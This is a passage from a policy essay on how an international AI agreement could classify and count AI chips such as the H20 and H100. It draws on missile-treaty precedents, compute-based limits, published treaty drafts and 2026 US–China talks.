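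Treaty disputes also move slowly compared with chip design. Washington said firmly that the SS-25 was a new type only after two years of tests. Nvidia used to release a new generation every two or three years but now does so about once a year, according to IFP, so it could release two generations during a dispute that long. A treaty's commission would therefore need to classify new chips in months, though older disputes would stay relevant for a while because companies have used each recent generation to train leading models for about four years.

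The most serious difference is that nobody can watch a chip test from outside the way each side watched the other's missile flights. To keep flight data available, START banned most encryption and also encapsulation, which the Federation of American Scientists' commentary describes as recording the data on board and recovering it later instead of broadcasting it. Chip test results are like encapsulated flight data, because they stay inside a building unless the owner shares them. A satellite may reveal a large data centre, but not which grade of chip is inside.

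However, inspectors could take a chip to a laboratory, run any program on it and cut it open, which they could never have done with a working SS-25. Whether chips are easier to classify than missiles therefore depends mainly on how much access governments allow.

### Adding up performance instead

A treaty might avoid these disputes by measuring the performance of every chip and limiting only the total. An H20 would add less to the total than an H100, a two-die package would add more than a single-die one, and companies would gain nothing by renaming a chip. The export rules already contain such a limit. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 generally requires a licence to supply controlled chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies based in China access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance (TPP). According to National Law Review's *BIS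 Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit also applies to linked data centres that share work.

At 15,824 points per H100, an operator could provide 758 H100s and stay within the limit. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting computing power in other countries. A limit on the number of one type of chip would have done this badly, because an operator could get around the limit by mixing several types.

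But the total still needs a value for each chip, and nobody is going to test them all. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of proposals for international AI agreements, cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Inspectors would test a sample and apply the result to the other chips of the same kind. They would first need a type rule to decide which chips were the same kind.

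Sampling could work well once the treaty's parties had decided on a type rule. If a country declared 100,000 H20s and 5 percent of them were really H100s, inspectors who tested 60 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one H100. But firmware could slow an H100 to the speed of an H20 during the test, so the inspectors would have to examine the die as well as measure the speed. Since they would find a GH100 die in both models, they would still need to know whether the treaty classified a chip by its measured speed or by the speed its die could reach.

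A supporter of adding up performance could answer that New START replaced fixed warhead counts for missiles with declarations and random checks. A chip registry could do the same by recording a serial number and a declared throughput for every chip. This would remove most of the reason for the margin rule, because a new type would no longer get a new count. However, chips could still have hidden capacity, because a speed test shows only that a chip can run at least as fast as it did in the test, whereas an inspector who looked under a missile's nose could count the warheads it carried that day. Governments would still need to agree on the most that each die design could do, even if they no longer used that figure for the count.

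### What published proposals say

The most detailed draft from this period is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They imagine a coalition led by the United States and China. They define AI chips as specialised circuits designed mainly for AI, including hardware built for other purposes that can be effectively repurposed, and leave the precise definition to an annex. In their notes, they write that there is no clear line between AI chips and other chips.

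They add up computing power instead of relying on such a line. Their unit is the H100-equivalent, which is 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 15,824. Any group of connected chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

Under the computing power limit alone, an owner could keep 106 H20s outside monitoring. The memory limit reduces that to 13, because it is set at the memory of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes, and 14 H20s have more than that. The same calculation gives nine H200s or ten 910Cs. Under this draft, the H20's reduced throughput would not help its owner avoid monitoring, whether or not Nvidia's cuts were permanent.

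That works for deciding which sites to monitor. But Scher and colleagues also let the agreement's governing council limit how many AI chips countries produce each year, and the draft does not specify whether an H20 would count as much toward that limit as an H100. Countries would have to register the "type" and serial number of every chip in a large cluster, but the definitions don't cover "type". Neither the definitions nor the articles on consolidating chips and monitoring their production contain a rule for chips that a company has cut down, graded or renamed.

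The nearest provision in Scher and colleagues' draft would treat a broken, defective or surplus chip as a working one until officials certified its destruction. If the same principle applied to disabled parts of working chips, an H20 would count as an H100. That would be stricter than the exemption rule, because only proof of destruction would be enough. The draft doesn't apply the principle this way, and negotiators might have good reasons not to, since every H100 also has some disabled units.

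Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals, including this one. They write that an agreement that limits computing power must specify which chip types to track, but their own analysis does not depend on any particular type. Seven of the eight include a registry of where chips are, and two would restrict a chip's speed or number formats. None of the policies Koopmanschap and Barten list would settle whether a restricted chip still belongs to its old type.

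Two of the proposals would ban data centres faster than 10 billion billion and 100 billion billion operations per second, respectively. Those limits equal about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at 16 bits per operation, or half as many at 8 bits. Koopmanschap and Barten's summary doesn't give the bit length.

Another of the eight, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) by Baker and colleagues, deliberately avoids defining large-scale computing precisely. They worried that an exact number would imply that someone knew a particular quantity to be especially significant. They list older AI chips such as the A100 and powerful gaming cards such as the RTX 5090 as possible edge cases, and calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s. The RTX 4090's TPP gives the same ratio. Gaming cards are therefore a problem for any of the four draft rules, which would first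 need to define an accelerator.

Proposals that concentrate on finding data centres and checking what runs in them understandably lack rules for modified chips. But without such rules, it is unclear how much a large stock of H20s would count for.

### US–China talks in 2026

In 2026, the American and Chinese governments held several rounds of talks that touched on AI, but the public accounts mention no attempt to define or count chips. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, China listed eight results, including a dialogue on AI risks but not export controls, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the American side had taken national security export controls "off the table" in the trade talks.

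On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to use the new dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced the limit on remote access. China's account of the meeting covered AI safety but not the chip restrictions, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported. The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,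 Bessent says* (2026).

Officials may have discussed chip definitions in private, but there is little sign that they were ready to. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that US-China relations allowed, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments probably need to define a reportable AI incident before they define chips. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, told VOA that they would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government notifies the other.
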